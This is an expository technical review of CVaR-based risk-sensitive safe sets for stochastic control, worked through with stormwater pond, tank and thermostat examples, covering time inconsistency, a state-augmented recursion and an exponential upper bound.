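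Both older definitions reappear at the ends of the α scale. *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues, 2019) includes α = 0, where CVaR becomes the worst outcome, ignoring events of probability zero. In the toy pond, α = 0.0001 is already small enough for J_α(x) to equal the worst-case violation, x + 5, because the tail then contains only the run with two cloudbursts.

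At α = 1, CVaR is the mean. If g is the indicator that equals 1 outside K and 0 inside, the mean of G is the probability of leaving K. With r set to the tolerated probability ε,

S(1, ε) = { x : min over policies of P(the trajectory leaves K) ≤ ε },

which is the probabilistic safe set of Abate and colleagues. The first 2019 paper requires g to be negative inside K, so there Chapman and colleagues subtract ½ from both the indicator and the threshold. This changes nothing of substance.

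### What r = 0 guarantees

Chapman and colleagues also state a lemma for r = 0, which says that if x is in S(α, 0), some policy keeps the probability of leaving K at or below α. The lemma is almost true. If it held exactly, S(α, 0) would be a subset of the probabilistic safe set.

The 2019 paper defines K as the states with g strictly below 0, so a trajectory leaves K when G ≥ 0. The proof relies on the claim that if CVaR_α(G) ≤ 0, then P(G ≥ 0) ≤ α. This claim can fail at the boundary, because if G is always exactly 0, its CVaR is 0 at every α while P(G ≥ 0) is 1. For example, a pond that fills exactly to the rim in every storm would be in S(α, 0), but it would leave K = [0, 5) every time.

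If the CVaR of G is at most 0, then P(G > 0) ≤ α. VaR is never larger than CVaR, so VaR is also at most 0. By definition, G is at or below VaR with probability at least 1 − α.

The lemma can fail only when trajectories touch the boundary but never cross it. If G ≥ 0 with probability greater than α, the worst α fraction of its values are all at or above 0, so their average can be 0 only if they are all exactly 0. Counting the rim as part of K repairs the lemma, and so does choosing any r below 0. This case would hardly ever arise with continuously varying water levels, but it could easily arise in a simulator that treats water above the rim as lost and caps the level at 5 ft. Every starting level below the rim would then belong to S(α, 0), no matter how often the pond spilled.

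Reliability engineers use a closely related quantity, the buffered failure probability. *S-BORM* (2022), a paper on designing reliable engineering systems, defines it as the tail fraction whose average is exactly zero. It is never smaller than the probability of the strict event, Y > 0. For the toy pond starting at 2 ft, the actual probability of leaving K is 2.0% and the buffered probability is 4.6%. Because 4.6% is below 5%, the 2 ft level is in S(0.05, 0). From 3 ft, the probability of leaving K is only 3.0%, but the overflows are large enough to bring J to 0.84 ft at α = 0.05, so that level is excluded.

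All this assumes that g is negative inside K. If g is zero there, as in Samuelson and Yang's distance, a tail average of zero allows no violation. They prove that at δ = 0 their set contains exactly the states from which the system can stay in K with probability 1, for every α. A threshold of zero can thus mean "at most an α chance of overflow" if g is negative when the pond isn't full, or "no chance of overflow" if g is zero then.

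### How likely a large violation can be

When r is positive, membership says nothing about how often small violations happen. A pond that overflows by half a foot in every storm satisfies r = 0.5 at every α. It does limit the probability of large ones. Suppose that G is never negative, that CVaR_α(G) ≤ r, and that c is greater than r. Then

P(G ≥ c) ≤ αr/c.

To derive this bound, let p = P(G ≥ c). If p were at least α, the adversary could put all its weight on runs with G ≥ c, and CVaR would be at least c, which is more than r. So p < α. The adversary can then multiply the probability of each run with G ≥ c by 1/α, giving these runs a total weight of p/α, and spread the remaining weight over the other runs. The other runs contribute at least zero, so the expected cost is at least cp/α. CVaR is at least this expected cost and at most r, so cp/α ≤ r, which is the bound.

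With α = 0.05 and r = 0.5 ft, the probability of an overflow of 2 ft or more is at most 0.05 × 0.5/2 = 1.25%, and the probability of 5 ft or more is at most 0.5%. The 1.25% bound can't be improved without more information, because a pond that overflows by exactly 2 ft in 1.25% of storms and otherwise not at all has a CVaR of exactly 0.5 ft. A limit of 0.5 ft on the mean, which is the case α = 1, would allow a 2 ft overflow in a quarter of storms.

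The bound can fail if G can be negative, as the toy pond shows. Starting from 2 ft, J is −0.16 ft at α = 0.05, which is below 0.5. The bound would then limit the probability of an overflow of 2 ft or more to 1.25%, but the actual probability is 1.99%. The worst 5% of runs consists of about 2% with a cloudburst and 3% in which the pond stays a foot or two below the rim. With g(x) = x − 5, those 3% have negative scores, which offset the positive scores from the floods. If g is instead max(x − 5, 0), J rises to 0.85 ft and 2 ft is no longer in the safe set for r = 0.5.

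So r is literally a tail average of overflow only when g is clipped at zero. A signed g still gives a valid safe set, but its threshold is harder to explain to the people downstream. If g never falls below −m, adding m to every score gives the weaker bound α(r + m)/(c + m), which is 3.9% for the toy pond, where m = 5.

### Why the tail average

A designer could replace CVaR in the definition with VaR, variance or some other summary. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2022) compares several of these summaries on two decisions whose costs have the same mean and standard deviation, so any rule based only on those two numbers rates the decisions as equal. The first decision has the lower VaR for the worst fifth of outcomes, 0.106 against 0.122, although its worst outcomes are worse. CVaR for the same fifth reverses the ranking, at 0.404 for the first decision and 0.230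 for the second.

Variance also penalises good luck. Suppose one pond overflows by 4 ft in half of all storms and not at all in the rest, while another overflows by 4 ft in every storm. The mean plus the variance is 2 + 4 = 6 for the first and 4 + 0 = 4 for the second, so choosing the lower sum means choosing the pond that always floods. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) gives an example with the same structure, in which the mean-variance scores of two controllers are 3.75 and 3.4375. A robot that minimises this score picks the second controller, even though monotonicity rules it out.

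The exponential criterion avoids that failure but has a different objective from CVaR. Chapman and colleagues compared the two on a stormwater system and a temperature system, and found that the exponential criterion can lower the mean and variance of the cost without minimising the average of the worst outcomes. Wei, Fauß and Chapman (2021), in *CVaR-based Safety Analysis in the Infinite Time Horizon Setting*, report that a more cautious setting of the exponential criterion can instead raise both the mean and the variance.

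A stronger alternative applies a risk measure at every step to the current cost plus the risk of all later costs. Dynamic programming handles such nested measures easily, but Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021) object in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* that the result is hard to interpret. A 5% CVaR nested over two steps measures something like the worst 5% of the worst 5% of outcomes, and after 48 steps it is hard to tell which storms the number reflects.

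Another argument for CVaR is axiomatic and goes beyond coherence. Royset cites a theorem by Wang and Zitikis that singles out CVaR, up to the choice of α, by four properties. The distinctive one is "no reward for concentration", which roughly means that losses peaking in the same stress event get no discount when added together. This property suits two ponds that flood in the same storm. The strength of the argument is debatable, since the theorem doesn't single out CVaR for a designer who rejects that property. The plain meaning of α seems to be a better reason to use CVaR.

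### Peak or total

The choice of G as a maximum is separate from the choice of CVaR and depends on what causes the damage. In a pond that drains by gravity through an uncontrolled outlet, the water level determines the rate of outflow. Chapman and colleagues point out that the peak level therefore determines the peak load on the pipes downstream. A pipe that is too small for that load fails even if the peak is brief.

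Other harm accumulates as the system runs, and Wei and colleagues note that a cumulative cost represents it. They mention both the maximum flood level and the overflow volume as measures of an overflow's size. Suppose one storm puts a pond 1 ft over the rim for a single five-minute step, and another puts it 0.9 ft over for three hours, or 36 steps. The first storm has the higher maximum, 1 against 0.9, but the second has the larger sum of violations, 32.4 against 1. For a flooded basement or a sewage spill, the second storm is surely worse.

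To use the total, the designer replaces G with the sum of g(x(t)) over the run and keeps the rest of the definition. Nesting still holds, and the bound αr/c still holds if the sum is never negative, with r and c now measured in foot-steps instead of feet. The designer must now clip g at zero, because with g(x) = x − 5, twelve steps at a harmless 3 ft would add −24 to the sum and cancel most of the three-hour flood's contribution.

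For the indicator, the maximum shows whether the trajectory ever left K, while the sum counts the steps spent outside. At α = 1, the set based on the sum therefore limits the expected time outside K rather than the probability of leaving it. A designer who cares about both the peak and the total can compute a set for each. But a starting state in both sets may not be safe in both senses under a single policy, because the policy that limits the peak may differ from the one that limits the total.

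## The first algorithm: tracking the risk level, 2019

To compute a risk-sensitive safe set, Chapman and colleagues needed J_α(x), the lowest CVaR of G that any policy can achieve from the starting state x. Ordinary dynamic programming can give the wrong policy and the wrong value of J_α(x), even in a problem with only one decision.

### A plan that looks wrong later

In this example, α = 0.6, so the worst 60% of outcomes count. A storm occurs with probability 0.5 and costs 10. Otherwise the weather is mild, and the controller chooses between a sure cost of 4 and a gamble that costs 9 with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.8.

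Seen from the start, the worst 60% consists of the storm, which has probability 0.5, and another 0.1 from the mild branch. The gamble costs 9 in exactly 0.1 of all runs (0.5 × 0.2), so these runs fill the rest of the tail. The two plans compare as follows:

- Sure cost: (0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 4)/0.6 = 9.0
- Gamble: (0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 9)/0.6 = 9.83

The sure cost is better. But suppose the weather turns out mild, and the controller then applies CVaR at α = 0.6 to the remaining cost. The sure cost still has a CVaR of 4, while the gamble's CVaR is 0.2 × 9/0.6 = 3, so the gamble looks better.

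This is why working backwards with a fixed α gives the wrong answer. The procedure handles the mild branch first, where it picks the gamble and records a value of 3. One step earlier, it combines 10 and 3 into (0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 3)/0.6 = 8.83. No policy achieves 8.83, since the gamble gives 9.83 and the best plan gives 9.0. With a threshold of r = 8.9, the procedure would wrongly put the starting state in the safe set.

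CVaR is therefore time inconsistent, so a policy that is optimal when viewed from the start may not be optimal from a later time. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, point out that Bellman's principle of optimality is vague until someone specifies what "optimal" means at later stages. They give each later stage its own objective, which depends on what has happened so far. They call an optimal policy time consistent if, from each later stage onward, it is optimal for that stage's objective.

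When the objective is expected cost, the natural later objective is the expected cost given the history, and the two don't conflict. In the storm tree, the gamble has an expected cost of 1.8, against 4 for the sure cost, and is the better choice both from the start and later. When the objective is the worst-case cost, both plans have a worst case of 10 from the start, so both are optimal then, but only the sure cost is still optimal once the weather is mild. Shapiro and Pichler prove that in such cases, under weak assumptions, at least one optimal policy is time consistent.

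Pflug and Pichler (2015) argue in *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals* that the mean and the worst case are the only time-consistent risk measures if the decision maker applies the same measure at every stage. There is therefore little hope of finding a time-consistent measure between them.

### Precommitment

A controller that precommits chooses a whole policy at the start and keeps to it, even when a later evaluation would favor a different one. The definition of a risk-sensitive safe set assumes precommitment, because it uses each policy's CVaR at the start. With r = 9.5, the start of the storm tree is in the safe set, but only if the controller will take the sure cost when the weather is mild. A controller that replans at α = 0.6 will gamble, which raises the CVaR to 9.83, above the limit.

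Precommitment seems right for an engineer deciding how large to build a pond, because the engineer makes that decision once, before any storm. The case for it is weaker for an operator in the middle of a run. Once the weather is mild, the storm can no longer happen, and keeping to the plan gives a cost of 4, while the gamble would give 1.8 on average.

Precommitment can also require an agent to take more risk after bad luck. Gagne and Dayan (2021) give an example in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, with rewards and α = 0.1. An agent receives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise lands in a bad state. There it can accept 0, or take a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1. The bad state makes up exactly the worst 10% of outcomes, so an agent planning from the start considers only the average reward there and prefers the gamble, which averages 0.7. An agent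 that applies α = 0.1 again on reaching the bad state considers only the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes, the loss of 2, and refuses it.

They also showed the difference by simulating agents on a grid above a lava pit. Leaving on the right earns 3, leaving on the left loses 2, and falling in loses 15. An agent can slip downwards on any move, and is twice as likely to slip when moving right. At α = 0.18, the precommitted agent heads right from every square, including those just above the lava. An agent that reapplies α = 0.18 at each square sets off to the right but turns back if it slips. A third agent, which uses nested CVaR, goes left from the start.

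### A sum instead of a maximum

Chapman and colleagues faced a second difficulty because their cost G is a maximum rather than a sum. In a sum, a known present cost c can be taken outside the CVaR, since the CVaR of c + Z is c plus the CVaR of Z. This does not work for a maximum. Suppose the worst violation so far is 5 and the worst still to come is 0 or 10 with equal probability. At α = 1, where CVaR is the mean, the expected maximum is 7.5, but the maximum of 5 and the expected future violation is 5.

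Chapman and colleagues therefore replace the maximum violation with a sum of exponentials. The cost at each step becomes

c(x) = β · e^{m·g(x)},

where m and β are positive constants. A large m makes the worst moment dominate the sum, and β only rescales the numbers so that a computer can handle them. In the pond test m is 10 and β is 0.001, so each extra foot of water multiplies the cost by about 22,000. A step at the rim costs 0.001, while a step half a foot over it costs 0.15.

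The set that they compute is

U(α, r) = { x : min over policies of CVaR_α( c(x(0)) + … + c(x(N)) ) ≤ β · e^{m·r} }.

The computed set is an inner approximation of the risk-sensitive safe set S(α, r). The sum is at least β · e^{m·G}, because that is one of its terms and the others are positive. So if the tail average of the sum is at most β · e^{m·r}, the tail average of β · e^{m·G} is too. Because the exponential curves upwards, the average of e^{m·G} over any set of runs is at least e raised to m times the average of G. The tail average of G is therefore at most r. Raising m brings the sum closer to the maximum, but it also gives the most extreme runs in the tail more weight, which can make the computed set smaller.

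### Dividing the risk level between branches

The algorithm still has to compute the CVaR of the sum, and a fixed α does not work. Pichler (2011) had already proved in a preprint that CVaR splits over time if the risk level may vary with what happens. Pflug and Pichler extended this result to coherent risk measures in general, and Chapman and colleagues use the version for CVaR.

Let y be the current risk level and Z the sum of the costs still to come. For a fixed policy,

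CVaR_y(Z) = max over ξ of E[ ξ(w) · CVaR_{y·ξ(w)}(Z given w) ], where 0 < ξ(w) ≤ 1/y and E[ξ] = 1.

An adversary multiplies the probability of each disturbance w by a factor ξ(w), as in the earlier reweighting formula for CVaR. The same factor now also multiplies the current risk level y, so the risk level for the next step is y · ξ(w). Since ξ averages 1, the new levels average y.

In the storm tree with y = 0.6, no factor may exceed 1/0.6 = 5/3. The adversary gives this maximum to the storm, which leaves 1/3 for the mild branch. The new risk level is 0.6 × 5/3 = 1 after a storm and 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 after mild weather. Every run with a storm is in the tail, so only the average cost after a storm matters. Of the runs with mild weather, only the worst fifth are in the tail. Adding up the branches with the sure cost gives

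0.5 × 5/3 × 10 + 0.5 × 1/3 × 4 = 9.0,

as it should. At a level of 0.2 the gamble's CVaR is 9, so the controller no longer wants to switch to it. Changing the risk level has removed the inconsistency.

The controller here becomes more cautious after good luck and less cautious after bad luck. Gagne and Dayan say that this kind of updating justifies a form of the gambler's fallacy. Pflug and Pichler conclude that preferences must change as information arrives to stay consistent with the original goal. They also caution that the new risk measures depend on the problem and aren't a rule that someone could write down beforehand. In the storm tree, for example, the level of 0.2 depends on a storm being worse than anything that can happen in mild weather.

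In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) also interpret CVaR as the expected cost under the worst modeling errors within an error budget. An adversary may multiply the transition probabilities by different factors at every step, but the product of these factors along a run may not exceed 1/α. The current risk level is 1 divided by the remaining budget. In the tree, the budget starts at 5/3. After a storm it is 1, so the adversary cannot increase any later probabilities, and after mild weather it is 5.

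### The recursion and the unproved step

Chow and colleagues treated the risk level as part of the state, and Chapman and colleagues adapted their method. The augmented state is the pair (x, y), where x is the physical state and y the current risk level, which starts at α. The backward recursion is

J_N(x, y) = c(x), and

J_t(x, y) = min over u of { c(x) + max over ξ of E[ ξ(w) · J_{t+1}( f(x, u, w), y · ξ(w) ) ] },

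with the same conditions on ξ as before. The result J_0(x, α) then goes into the definition of U(α, r) in place of the true minimum.

For the storm tree, the recursion begins by solving the mild branch at every risk level.

| Risk level y in the mild branch | Sure cost | Gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 9 | Sure cost |
| 0.3 | 4 | 6 | Sure cost |
| 0.45 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | Gamble |
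| 1 | 4 | 1.8 | Gamble |

The maximization at the start then selects levels of 1 and 0.2 and returns 9.0, the correct value. During operation, the controller updates y after each disturbance and looks up the action for the current pair. It stores y instead of the whole history, which would require far more memory.

On a computer, y can take only a limited number of values, so Chow and colleagues draw straight lines between the grid points for the product y · J rather than for J itself. For a fixed policy, y times the CVaR is the total cost contributed by the worst fraction y of runs. As y increases, the added runs are progressively milder, so this total grows more and more slowly and its graph is concave. Maximizing over ξ then becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

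Chapman and colleagues conjectured that the recursion is exact, meaning that

J_0(x, α) = min over policies of CVaR_α( c(x(0)) + … + c(x(N)) )

for every x and α, where the policies choose the control from the augmented state. They left the conjecture unproved, and later work showed that it is false in general.

The recursion may not be exact because it changes the order of two choices. In the decomposition, the policy is chosen first, and the adversary then finds the worst way to divide the risk level among the branches. In the recursion, the adversary divides the risk level before the later decisions are made, since J_{t+1} already contains the best action for each level. The recursion is exact only if this order doesn't matter. It doesn't matter in the storm tree, but in general, choosing the later actions after the adversary's division can give a lower value than choosing them before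 it. The recursion can therefore give a J_0 that is too low, but never one that is too high. This is a problem for a safety method because it can admit states that do not belong in the set.

Chapman and colleagues called a closely related equality "the crux of the Conjecture" and believed it because of the 2015 paper. But according to the list of author contributions in their paper, Chapman found a "minimax error" in the 2015 paper.

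In September 2019, Chapman and colleagues offered a proof for a restricted class of systems and noted that Chow and colleagues had not shown the required equality. Their proof assumes linear dynamics, a closed, bounded and convex set of controls, and costs that are bounded, continuous and convex. Taken literally, these conditions allow only constant costs, because a convex function that is bounded over an entire space can't vary. To allow other costs, the theorem would at least have to require boundedness only over the states that the system can reach. The theorem also doesn't cover stormwater ponds, whose dynamics are nonlinear because the outflow depends on the square root of the water's height above the outlet.

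### The pond test

The first numerical test used the pond with one valve. Chapman and colleagues ran the recursion for all 48 steps on a grid of 66 water levels, from 0 to 6.5 ft, and nine risk levels, from 0.999 down to 0.001. The computation took about 3 hours 6 minutes on an ordinary laptop for the 594 grid points. Trying both valve settings at every point and step requires about 57,000 linear programs, so the laptop solved about five per second.

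For comparison, they simulated 100,000 trajectories from each grid point with the valve always open. They knew in advance that this policy is optimal for this pond, so the simulations estimate the true minimum directly.

The recursion's values differed considerably from the simulated ones. The difference averaged about 1.4 times the simulated value and was at most 18.7 times it. Because all the costs are positive, the recursion's value at that worst point was almost 20 times the simulated value. Relative to the recursion's own value, the average difference was 0.23 and the largest was 0.95. Chapman and colleagues report that the two estimates were similar except at the smaller risk levels.

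The exponential cost makes these discrepancies look worse than they are. With m = 10, a factor of 20 in cost corresponds to ln(20)/10, or 0.3 ft of water, and a factor of 2.4 corresponds to 0.09 ft. Much of the excess probably comes from the grid. The cost grows by a factor of 2.7 between water levels 0.1 ft apart, and a straight line between them runs up to 13% above the exponential curve. This error can build up over 48 steps. Sampling error also matters at the smallest risk level, where only 100 of the 100,000 trajectories fall in the tail.

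This pond can't really test the conjecture, although Chapman and colleagues took the results as empirical support for it. Opening the valve is best at every water level and every risk level, so the controller has no reason to respond to the adversary's division. With the policy effectively fixed, the recursion reduces to the decomposition, which is already a theorem. The experiment does test the numerical method, whose errors at the worst points were on the cautious side. The computed sets also lay inside the sets that Chapman and colleagues estimated by simulating G itself.

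The results indicated that the pond is "likely undersized", because even if it starts empty, the tail average of the overflow is at least 0.25 ft for most of the risk levels. Tail risk is hardly needed to reach this conclusion. If the runoff equals its mean at every step, an empty pond with an open valve reaches about 5.2 ft after four hours, which is over the rim. The runoff comes from a design storm, a synthetic storm based on historical rainfall, so the finding applies to that kind of storm, not to ordinary rain.

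The results also depend on the assumption that runoff is independent from one time step to the next. Chapman and colleagues averaged each runoff sample over the whole storm and fitted a distribution to these averages, but then drew a new value from it every five minutes, so the final level varies by little more than a tenth of a foot. If each storm kept a single draw throughout, the highest value, which has a probability of 12%, would fill an empty pond to about 2.2 ft above the rim. The grid could not represent that level, because the model caps levels at 6.5 ft.

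### Two connected tanks

The September 2019 paper has a harder example, for which nobody knew the best policy beforehand. Water flows by gravity in either direction between two tanks through an automated valve, and the second tank also has a drain. The grid has 51 levels for one tank, 66 for the other and 15 risk levels, for a total of 50,490 points. The computation took about 230 hours on a four-core machine. Chapman and colleagues note that parallel computing could shorten this, since the states at each time step do not depend on one another.

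They then simulated the computed policy 100,000 times from each pair of water levels and estimated the CVaR of the maximum overflow. If the estimate is clearly below r, a policy that meets the limit exists, so the starting state belongs in the model's safe set whether or not the conjecture holds.

The computed sets lay inside the simulated ones only when the cost threshold β · e^{m·r} was around 0.0001 or more. Below that, numerical errors became too large. With the constants in this example, r must be at least about 1.2 ft, so the method could not reliably handle smaller values such as 0.5 ft. Chapman and colleagues show results for r = 1.25 and r = 1.5 ft. But the model caps water levels at 1.5 ft above each tank's limit, so every state meets the 1.5 ft threshold under any policy, and only the comparison at 1.25 ft is informative.

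## A cheaper bound that stays on the safe side, 2019 to 2022

The 2019 algorithm used the risk level as an extra state variable, solved tens of thousands of linear programs, and relied on an equality that nobody had proved for ponds. In 2021, Chapman and colleagues computed an upper bound on the tail average instead of its lowest possible value. The calculation uses ordinary dynamic programming on the physical state, and the bound holds for nonlinear systems. They published the final version in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in December 2022.

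Their main theorem holds for every policy, every starting state and every positive constant γ:

CVaR_α(G) ≤ (1/γ) · log( (1/α) · E[ e^{γ·g(x(0))} + … + e^{γ·g(x(N))} ] ).

The logarithm is natural, and γ is the constant called m in the exponential cost of the 2019 algorithm. The right-hand side is easy to compute because it contains an ordinary mean and no CVaR.

### Three inequalities

Let Z be the sum of exponentials along one trajectory. The proof replaces the maximum with a sum, moves a logarithm out of the CVaR, and then replaces the CVaR with a mean.

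**From maximum to sum.** Z is at least as large as its largest term, e^{γG}, and at most N + 1 times that term. Taking logarithms and dividing by γ gives

G ≤ (1/γ) · log Z ≤ G + log(N + 1)/γ.

Since CVaR is monotone and positively homogeneous, CVaR_α(G) ≤ (1/γ) · CVaR_α(log Z).

CVaR_α(Z) is the largest mean of Z under any reweighting of the probabilities that the CVaR formula allows. Under each such reweighting, the mean of log Z is at most the logarithm of the mean of Z (Jensen's inequality), which is at most log CVaR_α(Z). Therefore CVaR_α(log Z) ≤ log CVaR_α(Z).

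**From CVaR to mean.** The adversary can multiply the probability of a run by at most 1/α. Because Z is positive, the reweighted mean is at most E[Z]/α. Combining the three inequalities gives the theorem.

In September 2019, Chapman and colleagues had used only the first two inequalities, so they still had to minimise the CVaR of Z. E[Z]/α is a crude upper bound on that CVaR, so using it instead can shrink the set for the same γ but not enlarge it. But the new set doesn't depend on the unproved equality.

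### What each inequality costs

Replacing the maximum with a sum adds at most log(N + 1)/γ to the bound. The increase is small if the water is much higher at one time point than at all the others. If the water instead stays at its peak for k time points and is much lower otherwise, the increase is about log(k)/γ.

Moving the logarithm doesn't loosen the bound if Z is the same in every run in the tail. The more the tail's outcomes differ, the looser the bound becomes, and a large γ makes this worse because the exponential then gives almost all the weight to the worst run.

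Replacing CVaR with the mean loosens the bound by exactly log(1/q)/γ, where q is the share of E[Z] that comes from the worst fraction α of runs. Equivalently, q = α · CVaR_α(Z) / E[Z]. When rare floods account for almost all of E[Z], q is close to 1 and the bound loosens very little. When all runs have the same Z, q equals α and the bound loosens by log(1/α)/γ.

The two-step toy pond, which has a 1% chance of a cloudburst in each step, shows how these drawbacks trade off. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of its total rise is 2.84 ft. Leaving the valve open is always best in this example, so the whole difference comes from the inequalities.

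| γ (per foot) | True CVaR (ft) | After replacing the maximum with a sum | After moving the logarithm | Final bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.84 | 4.23 | 4.85 | 8.53 |
| 1 | 2.84 | 3.40 | 5.00 | 5.36 |
| 5 | 2.84 | 2.92 | 8.76 | 8.76 |

The best γ is about 1.07, which gives a bound of 5.34 ft. For r = 1 ft, the computed set then contains only the empty pond, while the true set contains levels 0 to 3.

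The September 2019 paper states that increasing γ can reduce the gap between the computed set and the true one. Increasing γ does reduce the error from using the sum, as the third column shows, but it increases the error from moving the logarithm. For any α, the bound approaches the worst possible rise, 10 ft in this pond, as γ grows without limit.

Even the best γ can't close the gap. Since Z is at least e^{γG}, the bound is never below

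EVaR_α(G) = infimum over γ > 0 of (1/γ) · log( E[e^{γG}]/α ),

the entropic value-at-risk, which Ahmadi-Javid proposed in 2012. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) derives it from Chernoff's inequality, which limits a tail probability by the mean of an exponential. The derivation sets that limit equal to α, solves for the corresponding cost, and then chooses the best exponent. According to *RASR* (2022), EVaR is the tightest bound on VaR and CVaR that Chernoff's inequality can give. Like CVaR, it runs from the mean at α = 1 to the worst case as α approaches zero. For the toy pond it is 4.91 ft, so most of the gap between 2.84 and 5.34 ft comes from using exponentials at all and would remain if the maximum needed no approximation.

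### One calculation for every α and r

A designer wants the policy with the lowest bound. Dividing by α, taking the logarithm and dividing by γ don't change which policy that is, so it is enough to minimise the expected sum:

V_N(x) = e^{γ·g(x)}, and V_t(x) = e^{γ·g(x)} + min over u of E[ V_{t+1}(f(x, u, w)) ].

This is the standard recursion for an expected total cost. Neither α nor r appears in it. They enter only afterwards, in the definition of the computed set:

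U(α, r) = { x : (1/γ) · log( V_0(x)/α ) ≤ r } = { x : V_0(x) ≤ α · e^{γ·r} }.

After running the recursion once, the designer can test any combination of α and r by comparing the stored value V_0(x) with a threshold.

U(α, r) is an inner approximation of the risk-sensitive safe set S(α, r). If x is in U(α, r), the policy from the recursion has a bound of at most r, so by the theorem its CVaR is also at most r. The lowest CVaR over all policies is then at most r, so x is in S(α, r). The recursion also gives the operator a policy that meets the limit and depends only on the time and the current state.

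But this simplification means that changing α shifts the bound by the same amount at every state. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the bound by log(5)/γ, which has the same effect as lowering r by that amount. In the toy pond with γ = 1, the bound rises by 1.61 ft, while the true CVaR rises by 2.41 ft. In other systems, the true CVaR might hardly change, or might change at some states and not at others.

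The policy that minimises the expected exponential doesn't depend on α either, although the best policy may. In the storm tree from the discussion of time inconsistency, the sure cost has the lower CVaR at α = 0.6 (9.0 against 9.83), but the gamble has the lower mean (5.9 against 7.0), so it is better at α = 1. Minimising the expected exponential selects the gamble if γ is below about 0.25 and the sure cost if γ is above that, so no single γ gives the best policy at both values of α.

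### A tank that never overflows

For the storm tanks, Chapman and colleagues use a violation measure that is zero whenever the water is below the limit. Suppose that a system never overflows, so its true CVaR is zero at every α. Each exponential is then e^0 = 1. With 25 time points, Z is 25 in every run, and for γ = 22 and α = 0.001 the bound is

log(25/0.001)/22 = log(25,000)/22 ≈ 0.46 ft.

Every term of the sum is at least 1, so the bound can't fall below a fixed minimum at any state. The computed set is therefore empty for every r below 0.46 ft, even for a tank that can't overflow. The table gives the smallest threshold for which the set can contain any state.

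| α | γ = 10 | γ = 22 | γ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.32 ft | 0.15 ft | 0.06 ft |
| 0.05 | 0.62 ft | 0.28 ft | 0.12 ft |
| 0.01 | 0.78 ft | 0.36 ft | 0.16 ft |
| 0.001 | 1.01 ft | 0.46 ft | 0.20 ft |

An empty set can mean that the system is dangerous or that the inequalities are too loose for the chosen threshold. Comparing r with log((N + 1)/α)/γ before the calculation rules out the most extreme case of looseness.

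A violation measure that takes negative values inside K would lower these minimums. If g is at most −1 ft because the water always stays at least a foot below the rim, the bound at α = 0.001 is at most −1 + 0.46 = −0.54 ft. The threshold would then no longer be a tail average of overflow.

### Choosing γ

A very large γ makes the bound extremely sensitive to rare events, so the table alone does not justify choosing one. At γ = 22, a time point with 1 ft of overflow counts about 3.6 billion times as much as one without overflow. Suppose that one run in a million overflows by 1 ft at a single time point, and that there is no other overflow. At α = 0.05, this run adds only 0.00002 ft to the CVaR, but it raises the bound at γ = 22 from 0.28 to 0.51 ft. At γ = 10 the run barely changes the bound, which is 0.62 ft with or without it. At γ = 50 it raises the bound to 0.78 ft.

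A good γ therefore depends on the length of the run, on α, and on how severe the rarest outcomes are. Chapman and colleagues used 14 for their temperature example and 22 for the storm tanks. In a later two-tank study, Chapman, Fauß and Smith tried values from 10 to 120 in steps of roughly 10. They chose 20, which gave relatively large sets at the more cautious levels of α. They also noted that the right choice depends on the user's preferences.

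The runs had 21 time points, and the thresholds included 0.2 ft. Because of the minimum threshold, with γ = 20 a set for 0.2 ft can contain a state only if α is at least 21/e^4, or about 0.38. Of the five levels of α they examined, which ranged from 0.99 down to 0.00005, only 0.99 meets this condition.

The theorem holds for every γ, so a designer can compute sets for several values and take their union. Every state in these sets also belongs to the true set, so the union is still an inner approximation. Each additional value requires another run of the recursion. For one two-tank design, Chapman, Fauß and Smith reported that a run took about ten minutes on a laptop, while the exact method took about 13.5 hours on 30 processor cores.

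The method in effect brings back the exponential criterion from the 1970s, but the designer now expresses their attitude to risk through α and r rather than through the criterion's parameter, γ. A poor choice of γ only makes the computed set smaller than it needs to be.

The size of γ also affects the numerical work. In September 2019, Chapman and colleagues had to stop at γ = 13 because the linear-programming software had trouble with constraints of very different magnitudes. The new recursion solves no linear programs, but it still requires interpolation between grid points. If water levels are 0.1 ft apart and γ is 22, a straight line between two neighbouring levels runs up to 77% above the exponential curve, which is equivalent to about 0.03 ft of water. This error can accumulate from step to step. It is on the cautious side where the value function curves upwards, as the exponential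 does. The theorem covers only the exact solution of the recursion, so an inner approximation computed on a grid also needs an argument about the error the grid introduces.

### The thermostat

The temperature example has one state variable, the temperature, which should stay between 20 and 21 °C for 12 steps. Chapman and colleagues computed the sets for three differently shaped disturbance distributions, with γ = 14. The September 2019 paper had used a similar system with five-minute steps. With that paper's parameters and no disturbance, a room at 20.5 °C would warm by about 0.24 °C per step with the power off and cool by about 0.17 °C per step at full power. The controller can therefore keep the temperature near the middle of the range, but a shock of half a degree takes several steps to undo.

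Varying the shape of the disturbance is a sensible test, because a criterion based only on mean and variance would miss some of the differences. Suppose a disturbance is +0.4 °C with probability 10% and otherwise slightly negative, so that its mean is zero. Its mirror image, with a rare drop instead of a rare rise, has the same mean and variance. In the exponential average with γ = 14, one step of the first disturbance counts as a rise of 0.24 °C, and one step of the second as a rise of only 0.04 °C. The rare rise is therefore much worse near 21 °C, and the rare drop is much worse near 20 °C. The bound can reflect this difference even though its policy does not depend on α.

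The violation measure for temperature is −0.5 in the middle of the range. A room that stayed at exactly 20.5 °C throughout would have a bound of

−0.5 + log(13/α)/14,

which is −0.10 °C at α = 0.05 but 0.18 °C at α = 0.001. At γ = 14 and r = 0, the computed set must be empty once α falls below about 1.2%. Allowing negative scores makes r = 0 usable at moderate levels of caution, but not at extreme ones.

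### Two tanks, and what the comparison measures

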